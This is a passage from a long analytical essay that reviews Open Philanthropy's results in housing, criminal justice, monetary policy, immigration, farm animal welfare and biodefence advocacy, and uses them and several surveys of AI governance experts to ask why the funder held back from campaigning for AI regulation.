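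The harshest assessment came from YIMBY Law, an Open Philanthropy grantee. It studied five of the laws passed since 2021 and concluded that they had had "limited to no impact" on the housing supply, as CalMatters (2025), a news site, reported. Developers and owners got permits for only 140 homes under SB 9 in 2023. Two projects won approval under AB 2011 that year and eight the next. YIMBY Law found no projects under SB 4, or under SB 6, a law similar to AB 2011 with stricter labour rules. The group wanted these laws to work, which makes its conclusion more believable, but it also campaigns for stronger laws, which gives it a reason to stress the failings of existing ones. Its data came largely from cities' reports, which are unreliable.

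Sonja Trauss, who runs YIMBY Law, blamed the bargaining that gets a bill through the legislature. Unions won rules on wages and hiring, other groups won requirements to sell or rent some homes below the market price, and each condition made projects less profitable. In the two years after SB 9 passed, YIMBY Law also counted 140 local ordinances that it thought were meant to weaken the law, for example by limiting the size of new buildings. In 2024 the legislature passed another bill to cancel some of them.

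Backyard cottages and other small second homes on a lot are the big exception. Over about a decade, the state took away most of cities' powers to block these homes or impose fees, parking rules and union-hire requirements on them. Their share of all housing permits rose from almost nothing to about one in five, and more than 28,000 were permitted in 2023. Chris Elmendorf, a law professor, and Clayton Nall, a political scientist, argued that cottages became common because the laws allowing them came with so few conditions. The total number of permits hardly changed, so permits for other kinds of home must have fallen. But a family that builds a cottage in its garden would rarely have built apartments there instead, so most of the cottages are probably additional homes. According to Trauss, even these laws needed about five years of revisions before they worked well.

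Studies of other cities suggest that the effects of "upzoning", or allowing denser building, depend a great deal on the size and detail of the reform. A funder therefore couldn't tell whether tenants would gain just from knowing that a city had upzoned. Auckland, in New Zealand, upzoned about three-quarters of its residential land in 2016. The economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared construction in areas that were upzoned with construction in areas that weren't, before and after the reform. They estimated that it led to more than 20,000 extra homes over five years, around 4% of the city's housing. The main weakness of this design is that some builders may have moved from one area to the other, but the economists found that this was unlikely to explain the whole increase. In Chicago, Yonah Freemark studied a much narrower upzoning near train stations. He found no increase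 in building permits over five years, although property prices in the affected places rose.

Open Philanthropy's grantees clearly took part in several of the legal victories. California YIMBY sponsored SB 79 and had backed two earlier bills with much the same aim, which failed in 2018 and 2020. In New York, the grantee Open New York campaigned for City of Yes, the city's largest zoning reform since 1961. The funder's claims about its grantees' role have grown stronger. In March 2025 Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open New York had "played an important role". A year later, in his letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that grantees had "led the charge" on City of Yes and SB 79. He did not estimate in either passage how much more likely the grantees had made the result, and the mayor's planning department had drafted City of Yes.

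Even a small share of the credit could justify the money, though. By March 2025 Open Philanthropy had spent almost $27 million on housing. If each extra home is worth $200,000, in line with the staff's estimate for coastal California, the programme would need to add 13,500 homes to return 100 times its cost. City planners expect City of Yes alone to add 80,000 over 15 years, so about a sixth of the credit for it would be enough. A return of 1,000 times would take 135,000 homes, more than City of Yes is expected to add. These sums rely on a forecast by the planners who wrote the reform, and California's experience with SB 9 is a reason to discount such forecasts heavily.

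Open Philanthropy judged its housing work a success and expanded it. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) credited grantees with contributing to reforms in Washington state, Maryland and Massachusetts. They described a plan to spend at least $120 million over three years on housing, science policy and related causes, nearly three times what the organisation had previously committed to these fields. Half of the money came from Good Ventures. Berger and Reid limited the commitment to three years partly because, in their experience with other policy causes, "political winds can shift rapidly".

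### Criminal justice

Open Philanthropy did more to find out whether its goal was a good one in criminal justice than in the other three fields. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies based on experiments or natural experiments, such as the random assignment of defendants to strict or lenient judges. He obtained or reconstructed the data for eight of the studies and reran the analysis. He found serious problems in seven and came to a substantially different interpretation of four.

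His conclusion that having fewer prisoners would not increase crime comes from adding up three effects, which he set out in a summary for Open Philanthropy. The threat of prison may deter people from committing crimes. Prisoners can't commit crimes outside while they are locked up. And prison may make people more or less likely to offend after they leave.

Roodman thought deterrence was close to zero. In the studies that found any, making sentences 10% longer cut crime by only about 1%, and he doubted even that. Imprisonment does prevent crime while people are locked up. After California began holding fewer people for minor offences in 2011, each year of confinement avoided led to about 6.7 more property crimes, including 1.2 car thefts. But people who had spent longer in prison usually committed more crime afterwards. In four of the five studies that measured both effects in the same place,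 the increase in crime after release at least cancelled out the reduction during imprisonment.

Because he worked for a funder of prison reform, Roodman also built the strongest case he could against his own conclusion. He valued avoiding a year of confinement at $92,000, mostly from public savings and the value of a person's freedom. On the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, the extra crime would cost between $22,000 and $92,000, depending on the method used to price crime. Even at the higher figure, which he thought less reliable, the benefits would roughly equal the costs. He had also shown that published studies on the subject often fail a careful check, which is a reason for caution about any total built from them, including his own.

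It is harder to establish whether the programme reduced incarceration. American prisons and jails held about 2.3 million people in 2015 and about 1.9 million in 2023, but most of that fall came in 2020, when the pandemic slowed the courts and reduced jail populations. States had also begun passing reforms years before Open Philanthropy began funding the work.

Researchers have learned more about reform prosecutors, one of the programme's two main priorities. *Prosecutorial Reform and Local Crime Rates* (Agan, Doleac and colleagues, 2026) estimates their effects from differences in when and where they took office between 2005 and 2023. Convictions per resident fell by about 23–25% after a reform prosecutor took office. Felony charges fell by 22%, and drug convictions fell the most. The paper finds no clear effect on reported crime and rules out an increase of more than 10% in property or violent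 crime.

They also found no convincing evidence that reform prosecutors sent fewer people to prison. This is a serious disappointment for a programme that measured its success by incarceration and had backed prosecutors on the theory that prosecutors had caused most of the growth in prison numbers. The people who avoided a criminal record may still have gained a good deal, since a record makes it harder to find work and housing. The result is an average over many prosecutors, few of whom had help from Open Philanthropy, so it is better evidence about the idea behind the grants than about the grants themselves.

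These findings differ from those in an earlier version of the same paper, in which Agan, Doleac and colleagues (2025) found fewer charges and convictions only for nonviolent misdemeanours, with no change for felonies. The evidence on crime isn't settled either. Among the 100 largest American counties, those that switched to progressive prosecutors between 2000 and 2020 had crime rates about 7% higher than one would expect from counties that kept traditional ones. Property crime accounted for the difference. Crime fell in both groups, but faster under traditional prosecutors. Agan and colleagues could have missed a difference that small.

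A more worrying result comes from Panka Bencsik and Tyler Giles, who compared places where a Republican barely won election as prosecutor with places where a Democrat did, reasoning that such places are otherwise alike. According to their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *“Tough on crime” is good for young men* (2026), a Republican victory cut deaths among men aged 20 to 29 by 6.6%, mainly because fewer died from gunshots. Bencsik and Giles thought the main reason was that Republican prosecutors won more convictions, which bar many people from legally owning a gun. They calculated that one death was avoided for every 80 to 90 people who lost that right. A columnist sympathetic to tough prosecution doubted this explanation in City Journal's *Do Tough Prosecutors Save Lives?* (2026), because people can buy guns illegally.

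The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, because reform prosecutors mostly replace other Democrats in large cities, while close contests between the parties happen elsewhere. But if convictions save lives by keeping guns away from young men, a prosecutor who cuts felony convictions by a quarter could cause harm that would not show up in Roodman's review of prison terms.

Political support for criminal justice reform weakened before most of this research appeared. Murders rose by nearly 30% across the country in 2020, in places with and without reform prosecutors. San Francisco's voters removed their reform prosecutor, Chesa Boudin, in 2022. In 2024 Los Angeles County voted out George Gascón, another reformer, and Californians approved Proposition 36 by more than two to one. The measure restored tougher penalties for some theft and drug offences, undoing part of Proposition 47, whose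 passage in 2014 had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to back the Alliance for Safety and Justice.

Reformers have had better news lately. Biba (2026) reported in *North Carolinians Oust a Longtime Prosecutor Known for Fighting Innocence Claims* that in November 2026 voters in Forsyth County, North Carolina, defeated Jim O'Neill, a Republican who had been the county's prosecutor for 17 years. The winner was a former prosecutor who had become a public defender. Flenniken, Tashman and Mazaj (2026) of the advocacy group Vera Action argued in *A New Paradigm for Safety and Justice Takes Hold* that Democrats had won close races that month by offering both effective policing and crime prevention. Vera Action wants candidates to believe this. Its recommended message puts policing first, which shows how far reformers have moved since Cockburn's team set out to make the public less tolerant of prisons.

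Open Philanthropy had left the field by then. When Cockburn's team became Just Impact in November 2021, Open Philanthropy said it could do more good abroad, for example by paying for bednets or cleaner air in South Asia. It still praised the team for influencing other reformers' priorities, bringing in major donors and contributing to "some notable wins", which it did not list. It also saw the separation as an experiment. If it went well, Open Philanthropy might in future start programmes, let them mature and then make them independent.

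Open Philanthropy announced a generous parting grant of about $50 million over three and a half years, which its grant page now lists as $52 million. That is about $15 million a year, compared with the $25 million the programme had been spending. So the funder had concluded that the work was good, but not good enough to keep funding, before the recalls and the studies of reform prosecutors.

### Monetary policy

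The Federal Reserve moved a long way towards what the Fed Up campaign wanted. In August 2020 it said it would aim for inflation that averaged 2% over time, so after years below the target it could let prices rise a little faster for a while. It also said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment, meaning it would no longer raise interest rates just because unemployment was low. The next month it promised to keep rates near zero until the job market had recovered and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time.

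Nobody can say how much of this was due to Fed Up. Fed officials had their own reasons. Inflation had stayed below target for most of the previous decade even as unemployment fell, and with rates already low they had little room to cut them in a recession. But during its review the Fed also held public meetings where community groups described what a strong job market meant for their members, the kind of testimony Fed Up had been organising since 2014. The campaign may have made officials more willing to accept an argument their own economists were already making.

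Consumer prices then rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in about forty years. The Fed had kept its main rate near zero until March 2022.

In January 2022, when inflation was at 6.8%, Remmelt, a member of the effective altruism community, posted *Two tentative concerns about OpenPhil's Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy work* on the community's online forum. Remmelt claimed no expertise and had spent three hours on the post. The first concern was that the Fed was creating money on an unprecedented scale, so economists' models, which were based on past experience, might be badly wrong. The second was that the head of the Fed gets blamed for a downturn that follows a rate increase, and so will tend to ease policy in bad times and fail to tighten it in good ones. If that is right, political pressure pushes the Fed towards loose policy, the opposite of what Open Philanthropy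 assumed.

Other members of the forum disagreed about how serious this was. Peter McCluskey agreed that the Fed had been too worried about inflation from 2008 to about 2019, and saw little danger in creating money as such. He thought the Fed's mistake was committing itself in 2020 to a path for interest rates, rather than to a target that it would adjust rates to meet. Another commenter, lexande, defended the campaign, arguing that the pandemic would have done far more damage without such a generous response and that the resulting inflation was worth accepting.

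Peter Favaloro, who ran the grants, replied for Open Philanthropy that the staff had considered such risks with each grant and thought the benefits were larger. But he said they were "reevaluating this issue area" in light of economic conditions and might have more to say within months.

The case for the grants still partly holds. Inflation that year also passed 10% in the euro area, where the central bank followed a different strategy, so broken supply chains and the price of energy after Russia invaded Ukraine must have caused much of the inflation. Berger had also argued in 2015 that a mistake in this direction would be easier to correct than the opposite mistake, and he seems to have been right. The Fed raised rates above 5% by the middle of 2023. Inflation came down to about 3%, and unemployment stayed below 4%.

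Eight years and several million dollars after the first grant, it was still reasonable to argue either way about whether the Fed's new approach did good overall, because the answer depends on numbers that economists dispute. Berger had relied on studies in which a point of unemployment did 1.7 to 5 times as much harm as a point of inflation. Suppose, for illustration, that the new approach added two points to inflation for a year and took one point off unemployment. It would then have done a lot of good at the top of that range and slightly more harm than good at the bottom.

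In August 2025 the Fed dropped both its plan to make up for past low inflation and its reference to "shortfalls" of employment. It still accepts that unemployment can sometimes be very low without pushing prices up, so some of what the doves argued for has lasted.

Open Philanthropy turned away from American monetary policy before inflation peaked. In an interview that Remmelt quoted, Berger said the staff weren't actively winding the programme down, but hadn't been adding much to it and might at some point step back. He thought European central bankers had handled the years after 2008 much worse than the Fed, and wondered about working in Europe instead, though he admitted that an American funder knew less about it. Open Philanthropy shifted its focus to Europe in 2021. On its programme page, it cites the American recovery from the pandemic as proof of what a strong policy response can do.

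The European programme was short. Open Philanthropy had chosen Europe because it combined high unemployment with very low inflation, but by 2022 inflation there was high. A $2 million exit grant in May 2023, recorded in Good Ventures' *Dezernat Zukunft — Exit Grant*, gave a German think tank about two years of support and some money to pass on to similar groups. Longterm Wiki's *Positive Money Europe — Exit Grant* (2026) dates the last exit grant, $77,000 for Positive Money Europe, to April 2024. High inflation probably hastened these exits, but the higher cost-effectiveness bar could also have led to them.

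### Immigration

Immigration is the one field with little policy change to explain. Congress has not passed a major expansion of legal immigration since Open Philanthropy took up the cause. But presidents have made large changes on their own authority, in both directions. Donald Trump lowered the limit on refugees to 15,000 a year, Joe Biden raised it to 125,000, and Trump set it at 7,500 for the 2026 budget year. Changes this large would make it very hard to detect the effect of a $500,000-a-year grant to a legal aid group.

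A federal decision could also quickly undo a grantee's work. In January 2018 the US government took Haiti off the list of countries whose citizens could apply for seasonal farm visas, which two of Open Philanthropy's grantees had been helping Haitians to get.

Open Philanthropy began winding the programme down in 2020. That January, it made an exit grant to the Niskanen Center, covering about one more year. It had funded the think tank since 2015 so that Niskanen would be ready when politics improved, but the funding ran out at about the time a friendlier president took office. The staff may have decided that even a friendlier president would be unable to get Congress to act, but they did not wait for the opportunity they had been preparing for. Labor Mobility Partnerships also got an exit grant in 2020, though Open Philanthropy had only meant to help that group get started. According to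 Good Ventures, the International Refugee Assistance Project, one of the last regular grantees, received a final $1 million in July 2022.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund migration research after its grants for immigration advocacy ended. The same list includes $650,000 in October 2022 for a trial of seasonal migration in Niger, and $450,000 in November 2022 for the economist Michael Clemens, who had led the migration programme at the Center for Global Development.

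Open Philanthropy first funded immigration work because moving could benefit people from poor countries. Its immigration money now mostly supports the migration of highly skilled workers, which it funds under its innovation policy programme to speed up science and economic growth. Good Ventures' *Fund for Global Talent Mobility — High-Skilled Immigration Grants (2024)* lists $1.1 million for a fund that helps more people use existing visas, such as the O-1, for people with exceptional abilities. In June 2025 the fund received another $777,700 for a help desk for foreign students already in the United States, according to Longterm Wiki's *Talent Mobility Fund — Help Desk for International Students*.

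None of this requires a new law, which suggests that the staff still think immigration matters but have largely given up on persuading Congress. Of the four programmes, immigration is the clearest example of one that shrank because government would not act. Nothing that happened after 2014 gave the staff much reason to doubt that letting more people in would do good.

### What the results imply for AI

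Nearly all of this evidence came too late to influence what Karnofsky wrote about AI regulation in 2016. It can still help show whether his caution, and Muehlhauser's later doubts, were reasonable.

The housing results suggest that an early AI campaign would have been harder. YIMBY advocates agreed that cities should allow more homes and had economists on their side, yet several of the laws they won produced almost no homes because other interests had added conditions. Campaigners for AI rules would have faced the same bargaining without an agreed aim. Someone who favoured an early start could argue that the laws on backyard cottages were also weak at first, and improved because advocates noticed the problems and sought amendments. But those advocates could track the number of permits, and there is no similar way to measure whether a law is helping to prevent a disaster that may be decades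 away.

Monetary policy gives Muehlhauser's position its best support. The Fed's economists get new figures every month, and its officials mainly have to set one interest rate. If a funder could still be wrong about whether to push for a higher or lower rate, it had good reason to be unsure about rules for a technology nobody had built. The damage from a mistake was limited, though, because the Fed could change course within months. In criminal justice, Roodman could go further and argue that even a pessimist should expect reform to break even. Muehlhauser could not put a comparable limit on the harm a mistaken AI policy might do.

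Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund advocacy despite this uncertainty. It put more money into housing weeks after YIMBY Law reported that several of the new laws had achieved almost nothing, and without a public estimate of how much credit its grantees deserved. Since it accepted that much doubt about results in housing, it can't have avoided AI campaigns simply because their results would be hard to prove.

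## Surveys and recollections of people working on AI risk

In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that experienced people in AI governance couldn't agree on which goals to pursue. Open Philanthropy then funded a survey to ask more of them. In October and November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rethink Priorities sent the questionnaire to 229 people it believed knew the subject, and 107 answered.

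Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* presents the project as a response to the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had described. The questionnaire listed 53 possible intermediate goals, each more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a single project.

The researchers didn't publish the results openly. Readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) at first had to request access to a folder. In July 2023 Michael Aird (MichaelA), who helped run the survey, opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks of sharing it. He still asked readers to follow a policy on passing the contents on.

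Aird talked about the findings more freely in a podcast interview that year, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. As he remembered the wording, respondents had to imagine Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years, and say how excited or worried they would be. The scale ran from −3 to +3.

### What the field wanted in 2022

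| Support | Goals |
|---|---|
| Among the most popular | Secure and monitor very large clusters of AI chips around the world. Persuade staff at leading companies in democracies that advanced AI poses massive threats. Get the US or UK government to spend more on security features in AI chips. Help leading companies coordinate. Make war between great powers less likely |
| Also in roughly the top fifteen | More US or UK spending on AI safety research and cybersecurity. Stronger legal liability for companies whose AI products cause harm. More caution about publishing AI research. A better database of AI incidents |
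| Suggested by respondents themselves | Outside auditors for AI companies. Slower progress in AI. Better decisions by policymakers. Exercises to anticipate how AI will develop |
| Unpopular | More US or UK spending on AI research in general, other goals that would speed AI up, and goals with little bearing on extreme risks |

Advocates could have lobbied legislatures for several of these goals, because liability is set by law and governments decide their own spending. Muehlhauser had found people divided over whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer, but judging by the unpopular goals, most of these respondents didn't want governments to speed it up. The field had more of a common view on that question than his account suggests, though people who oppose a research subsidy could still disagree about restrictions.

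Turning the goals into proposals would have taken much more work. A liability bill has to specify which companies are responsible for which harms, and the survey didn't cover that. In mid-2023 Aird's team was still building a database of concrete policies the US government might adopt within five to ten years. He found it odd that nobody had made one before, but said the field was so small that no one had got around to it.

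Aird recalled that respondents' scores for a goal typically had a standard deviation of about 1.3, which he took as a sign of reasonable consensus. If the scores for a goal averaged +1, or "a little excited", and followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would have been worried about it. If the average was zero, about a third would have been worried and a third excited. Respondents were also fairly open to changing their minds. When asked how likely more research or debate was to change an answer, they gave ratings that averaged near the middle of the scale.

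So the survey supports only a weaker version of Muehlhauser's claim. People in the field weren't sure what to ask for, but by late 2022 they leaned the same way on a fair number of goals. When Open Philanthropy began funding the Fed Up campaign, its staff thought it only more likely than not that the campaign was pushing in the right direction.

The survey's design probably made the field look more united and more eager than it was. The researchers left out most of the ideas they thought were bad. They also asked about spending by Open Philanthropy, which respondents probably trusted to choose sensible projects. Aird thought many respondents would have expected harm if other people had pursued the same goals. Many respondents presumably worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded or might fund, which would have given them a reason to welcome more spending. Rethink Priorities itself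 had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

The researchers also left out field-building (recruiting and training more people) because they considered it obviously valuable, so the survey can't show whether respondents would have preferred a campaign to the training and research that Open Philanthropy was already funding. Aird noticed more interest in public advocacy than he had expected. That suggests opinion had begun to shift before ChatGPT, but Open Philanthropy learned of the shift too late to change the grants it made before 2023.

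Another survey soon afterwards, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023), found much stronger agreement about what leading AI companies should do. Of 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 rated 50 statements, and on average they agreed with every one. Almost all (98%) wanted companies to assess a system's risks before releasing it and to let outsiders audit it. It is easier to agree that a company should do something than that a government should force it to, and a campaign would have had to answer the second question.

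### Fears of doing harm

Respondents to the 2022 survey saw plausible ways for even their favourite goals to backfire. Aird gave examples of his own in the Hear This Idea interview. The limits the United States placed on chip exports to China in October 2022 might help a US-led group of countries control dangerous AI, but could also make China less willing to sign a treaty. Making officials more aware of the risks could lead them to impose rigid rules before companies had worked out good practices.

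He also kept a list of seven ways that well-meant work on AI risk could do harm. A bad policy might be hard to remove. One political party might adopt the issue, which would lead the other to reject it. Officials who had met an arrogant or unconvincing advocate might not listen to the next one. A misleading description of the problem, such as one that treats it mainly as a matter of Chinese misuse, might persist.

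Another danger on the list, with no counterpart in housing advocacy, is that publicity would lead more people to build advanced AI. Aird feared this, but Karnofsky's 2016 warnings don't mention it and focus instead on bad regulation and alienating AI researchers. People who hear that a technology could be immensely powerful may decide to get it first, even for unselfish reasons, since many would trust themselves with it more than they trust their rivals. Aird worried most about governments and successful entrepreneurs who hadn't yet thought much about AI, and a public campaign would be likely to reach both.

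Even so, Aird didn't think the possibility of harm was a good enough reason to wait. He said that almost any action on AI could plausibly go wrong, and that people should look for the actions that seem best on balance and be most careful about those that are hard to reverse. He complained that some people had heard how hard it was to get clarity and concluded that there was nothing to do. He thought the field's rough plans were good enough for some people to start acting on them, and that they could learn by doing so. Someone who urges officials to adopt an early version of a policy finds out whether they consider it at all reasonable, and if they don't, there may be no point in spending three years on research to perfect it.

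### The survey of AI safety leaders in 2026

By February 2026, leaders in the field wanted more advocacy. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisers asked guests to choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed "significantly more resources". Guests most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of the 58 respondents, or about nine, chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

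Advocacy and "policy and governance" were separate choices, so some of the support for policy work may have been for the kind of research and advice that Open Philanthropy had funded all along. The question was also about where extra money should go, so a respondent who wanted more of it to go to advocacy might still have thought that research should receive more overall.

The published results cover only guests who agreed to share their answers. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook and had given them memos promoting some of the same priorities the survey asked about. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, but thought many had probably answered before reading the memos. The guests also weren't looking back at 2016. Half of them thought there was at least a 50% chance that, by 2033, AI would be able to do more than 90% of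 the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who expect such AI within seven years have much less reason to wait for research than Karnofsky did when he wrote his warning. The two surveys can't show a trend, because the respondents and the questions were different.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a post on LessWrong, cites the survey as evidence that the field still hasn't acted on its own priorities. Its author estimates that AI safety in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author attributes this to a field that gives research more status than persuasion, and to funders who see a second group with the same message as redundant, although most people are persuaded by repetition. Research is also safer to fund, because at worst it wastes money, whereas advocacy can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law. The author thinks this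 argument no longer holds, because AI policy is already partisan. The author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does such advocacy, and tells readers to discount the post accordingly.

### Why so few people had prepared

In 2023, when newspapers and governments were suddenly paying attention to AI risk, a member of LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed the subject for years, asked why the community had no plan for that moment. The question was about public persuasion in general, not about Open Philanthropy, and most of those who replied probably had no say over its grants. They were also explaining past choices with hindsight.

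Euan McLean collected opinions more systematically for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Between March 2023 and February 2024 he interviewed 17 people, many of them technical researchers, and asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Nine said it had relied too much on abstract theory, and eight said it was too insular. Only three said it had underrated public outreach and policy. A commenter on McLean's post about these answers, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, pointed out that the counts don't show what the other interviewees thought, because McLean counted only the people who raised a subject. One interviewee, Ajeya Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, but the mistake McLean reported her raising was that some research groups had been too secretive.

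The person who started the LessWrong discussion suspected that the community had expected a sudden takeoff, in which an AI improves itself until it becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even days. In that case, voters and legislators would have no time to respond, and only technical work that was already finished could help. One reply agreed that most people worried about AI had once believed this, but said that it was no longer clearly the majority view and probably hadn't been the main cause.

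The explanation fits Open Philanthropy badly. Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank to advise officials over many years, which it would have had little reason to do if it had expected the whole thing to be over in a few weeks.

Several people remembered a general lack of faith in politics. Jamie Bernardi, who helped found a group that runs courses on AI safety, told McLean that many people had considered policy a dead end. Bernardi attributed this to doubts that people could solve coordination problems and to mistrust of governments among rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. A volunteer who had spent more than two years building a public information site about AI risk wrote on LessWrong that the community's thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach a wide audience.

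Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave McLean a harsher explanation, that people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. As a campaigner she has an interest in that conclusion, but it would help explain why so many people agreed for so long, without testing the idea, that politics was hopeless.

The claim that government can't be influenced appears again in these recollections. Open Philanthropy was funding campaigns in state capitals while some of its friends in AI safety were dismissing politics, so such doubts probably weren't why it held back. They may still have affected its grants, because if the people most worried about AI thought campaigning was pointless, few of them would have started a group like California YIMBY and asked for money.

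The first people to work on AI safety may also have lacked political skill. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* defended the field's early focus on technical research by guessing that they were, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean in political ability (about the seventh percentile of the population, if taken literally). The commenter thought they would probably have failed at politics and might have done harm, so it made sense to start on policy after people with a talent for it had joined. A reply to the 2023 question on LessWrong likewise doubted that turning computer scientists with no gift for talking to people into a media team would have helped.

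Aird's description of the field is less insulting but supports the same conclusion. In 2023 he thought that the team of about eight people he helped to lead made up roughly a tenth of the field, and that the field's median age was about 26. He had been teaching high-school mathematics a little over three years earlier. Open Philanthropy could still have looked for experienced campaigners outside the field if it had known what it wanted them to campaign for.

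Several replies on LessWrong returned to that problem. One commenter argued that nobody could have known in advance what to ask for or which objections to answer, so any plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. A safety researcher at an AI company admitted being surprised by how suddenly the public became interested. The researcher had assumed that the community would slowly ask for more as it persuaded more people, and now wished it had kept some "huge asks" ready.

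Even after ChatGPT, people in the field disagreed about the best-known request, a pause in AI development. Three of McLean's interviewees thought advocating a pause was a mistake, and one was in favour. Nora Belrose, who led research on the inner workings of AI models at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make safety research worse by confining it to weak models, and would push other research to places with looser rules. In 2016, Karnofsky had made much the same objection to early regulation. The disagreement is stronger evidence than most of these recollections because it was about a question still being debated and didn't depend on anyone's memory.

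Commenters also blamed low public interest. One wrote that for fifteen years ordinary people had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, with no sign that this would change so abruptly. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that he had seen a change coming. In 2022 he had noticed well-connected people becoming anxious about AI, and had expected Google to start treating it as a threat to its search engine once models scored well enough on a standard test of knowledge. He therefore cut back his technical research that year and spent the time on public outreach. Hendrycks had an obvious reason to advertise his foresight, since he mentioned in the same comment that his group was raising money. But his group also received Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant, the nearest to an exception among the funder's early AI grants.

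Low interest is a weak reason for a patient funder to hold back, and Open Philanthropy had funded immigration advocacy despite poor prospects.

### People who reject the premise

Some commenters who replied denied that the community had been unprepared. One thought public communication had gone very well since ChatGPT. This commenter said that leading researchers now took the risk of extinction seriously, newspapers were mostly sympathetic, polls showed that the public was receptive, and the British government was spending millions on AI safety, and credited twenty years of groundwork. Another asked what better thing Jason Matheny could have done than help write a national plan for AI research in 2016 and then found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

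If these commenters are right, Open Philanthropy's funding worked roughly as intended. It had paid for trained people and credible institutions, hoping they would be in place when governments started to listen. But nobody in the discussion could show that this groundwork caused the response, and ChatGPT alone would have drawn much attention to AI. The commenter who thought things had gone well also conceded that anyone who believes humanity urgently needs a strict international treaty could reasonably consider the same record a failure.

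## Comparing the programmes to test the explanations

If Open Philanthropy stayed out of AI campaigns for a particular reason, it should also have stayed out of campaigns in other fields where that reason applied. Comparing the programmes can therefore help check its motives without relying on anyone's memory.

People have offered five main explanations. Open Philanthropy may have thought advocacy couldn't change government policy, or preferred removing rules to adding them. It may have known which policies it wanted in the four domestic fields but not in AI, or found advocates it could fund in those fields but few in AI. Or different people may have made the decisions.

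The four fields alone are a weak test of the explanations, because Open Philanthropy picked them from a list of policy issues and so expected policy work there to be worthwhile. Farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness make the comparison more useful. Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare grantees asked for strict new rules, and it treated pandemics, like AI, as a global catastrophic risk.

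### Farm animals

In 2014 Karnofsky ranked the treatment of animals in industrial agriculture below criminal justice, immigration and monetary policy. Work on farm animals later became a full programme, and Open Philanthropy's *U.S. Policy* lists it beside the four fields.

Some of the programme's money went to people pressing companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, but Open Philanthropy also funded a campaign to change the law. In 2018 it recommended $4 million for the campaign behind Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that required cage-free housing and more space for laying hens, pigs and veal calves. The measure also applied to eggs, pork and veal that farmers elsewhere sold in California, so it regulated producers across the country. The grant was larger than any single grant to California YIMBY. It made up about 30% of the $13.31 million that the campaign committee raised,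 and the grant's funder was the committee's largest contributor, according to Ballotpedia's *California Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)*.

After voters approved the measure, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to help the Humane Society of the United States defend it before the Supreme Court, which upheld it. Lewis Bollard, who ran the programme, began his newsletter *A Big Supreme Court Win for Farm Animals* (2023) with "We won" and called the measure the country's strongest farm animal welfare law.

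The programme also sought new rules in Europe. A grantee, Compassion in World Farming, led an anti-cage petition that gathered more than 1.4 million signatures. According to Open Philanthropy's newsletter, the European Commission then announced that it would propose a law to phase out cages.

Ballotpedia reported that groups concerned with the treatment of animals organised the campaign committees on both sides of Proposition 12, and that an executive of the animal rights group PETA called the measure "regressive". So Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a campaign for a new law even though people who shared its aim disagreed about whether the law would help. It had good reason to be more confident about this law than about AI policy, because hens and cages already existed and inspectors could check whether farmers had given the animals more room.

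### Pandemic preparedness

Open Philanthropy was funding advocacy on pandemics in 2015, the year its staff called advocacy for AI regulation premature. That April, it gave $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials working out how the United States should protect itself against biological attacks and outbreaks. Former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge led the panel.

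The panel hadn't yet decided what to recommend. Open Philanthropy's staff found the field highly complex and didn't think they knew enough to set priorities themselves. They hoped to learn from the panel's choices, but they were also paying for publicity, since the panel had budgeted $104,000 of its roughly $570,000 for public relations firms. Open Philanthropy thought it possible, though unlikely, that it would actively oppose some of the recommendations. It cared most about a worldwide pandemic, while the panel also cared about weapons such as anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. The staff still called funding for this kind of policy work "robustly beneficial". They thought it received too little philanthropic money, and they expected the panel's recommendations to be better than existing policy. They also thought that setting priorities and building networks would help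 later reforms even if no policy changed soon.

The panel produced 33 recommendations, which the staff considered "practical and largely uncontroversial." In 2016 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1.3 million, and it later added $500,000. The panel planned to hire a government relations firm and persuade members of Congress, and the staff hoped for new legislation, among other results. A House defence bill and a Senate bill already included two of the panel's main ideas, a White House council to coordinate biodefence and a national strategy. The panel planned to focus on three to five recommendations, and Open Philanthropy approved the renewal before learning which ones. After a further grant in 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended two more, totalling $2.97 million.

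These grants make it less likely that Open Philanthropy was cautious on AI because it objected to advocacy about catastrophic risks in general, or because it needed to know exactly what its grantees would ask for.

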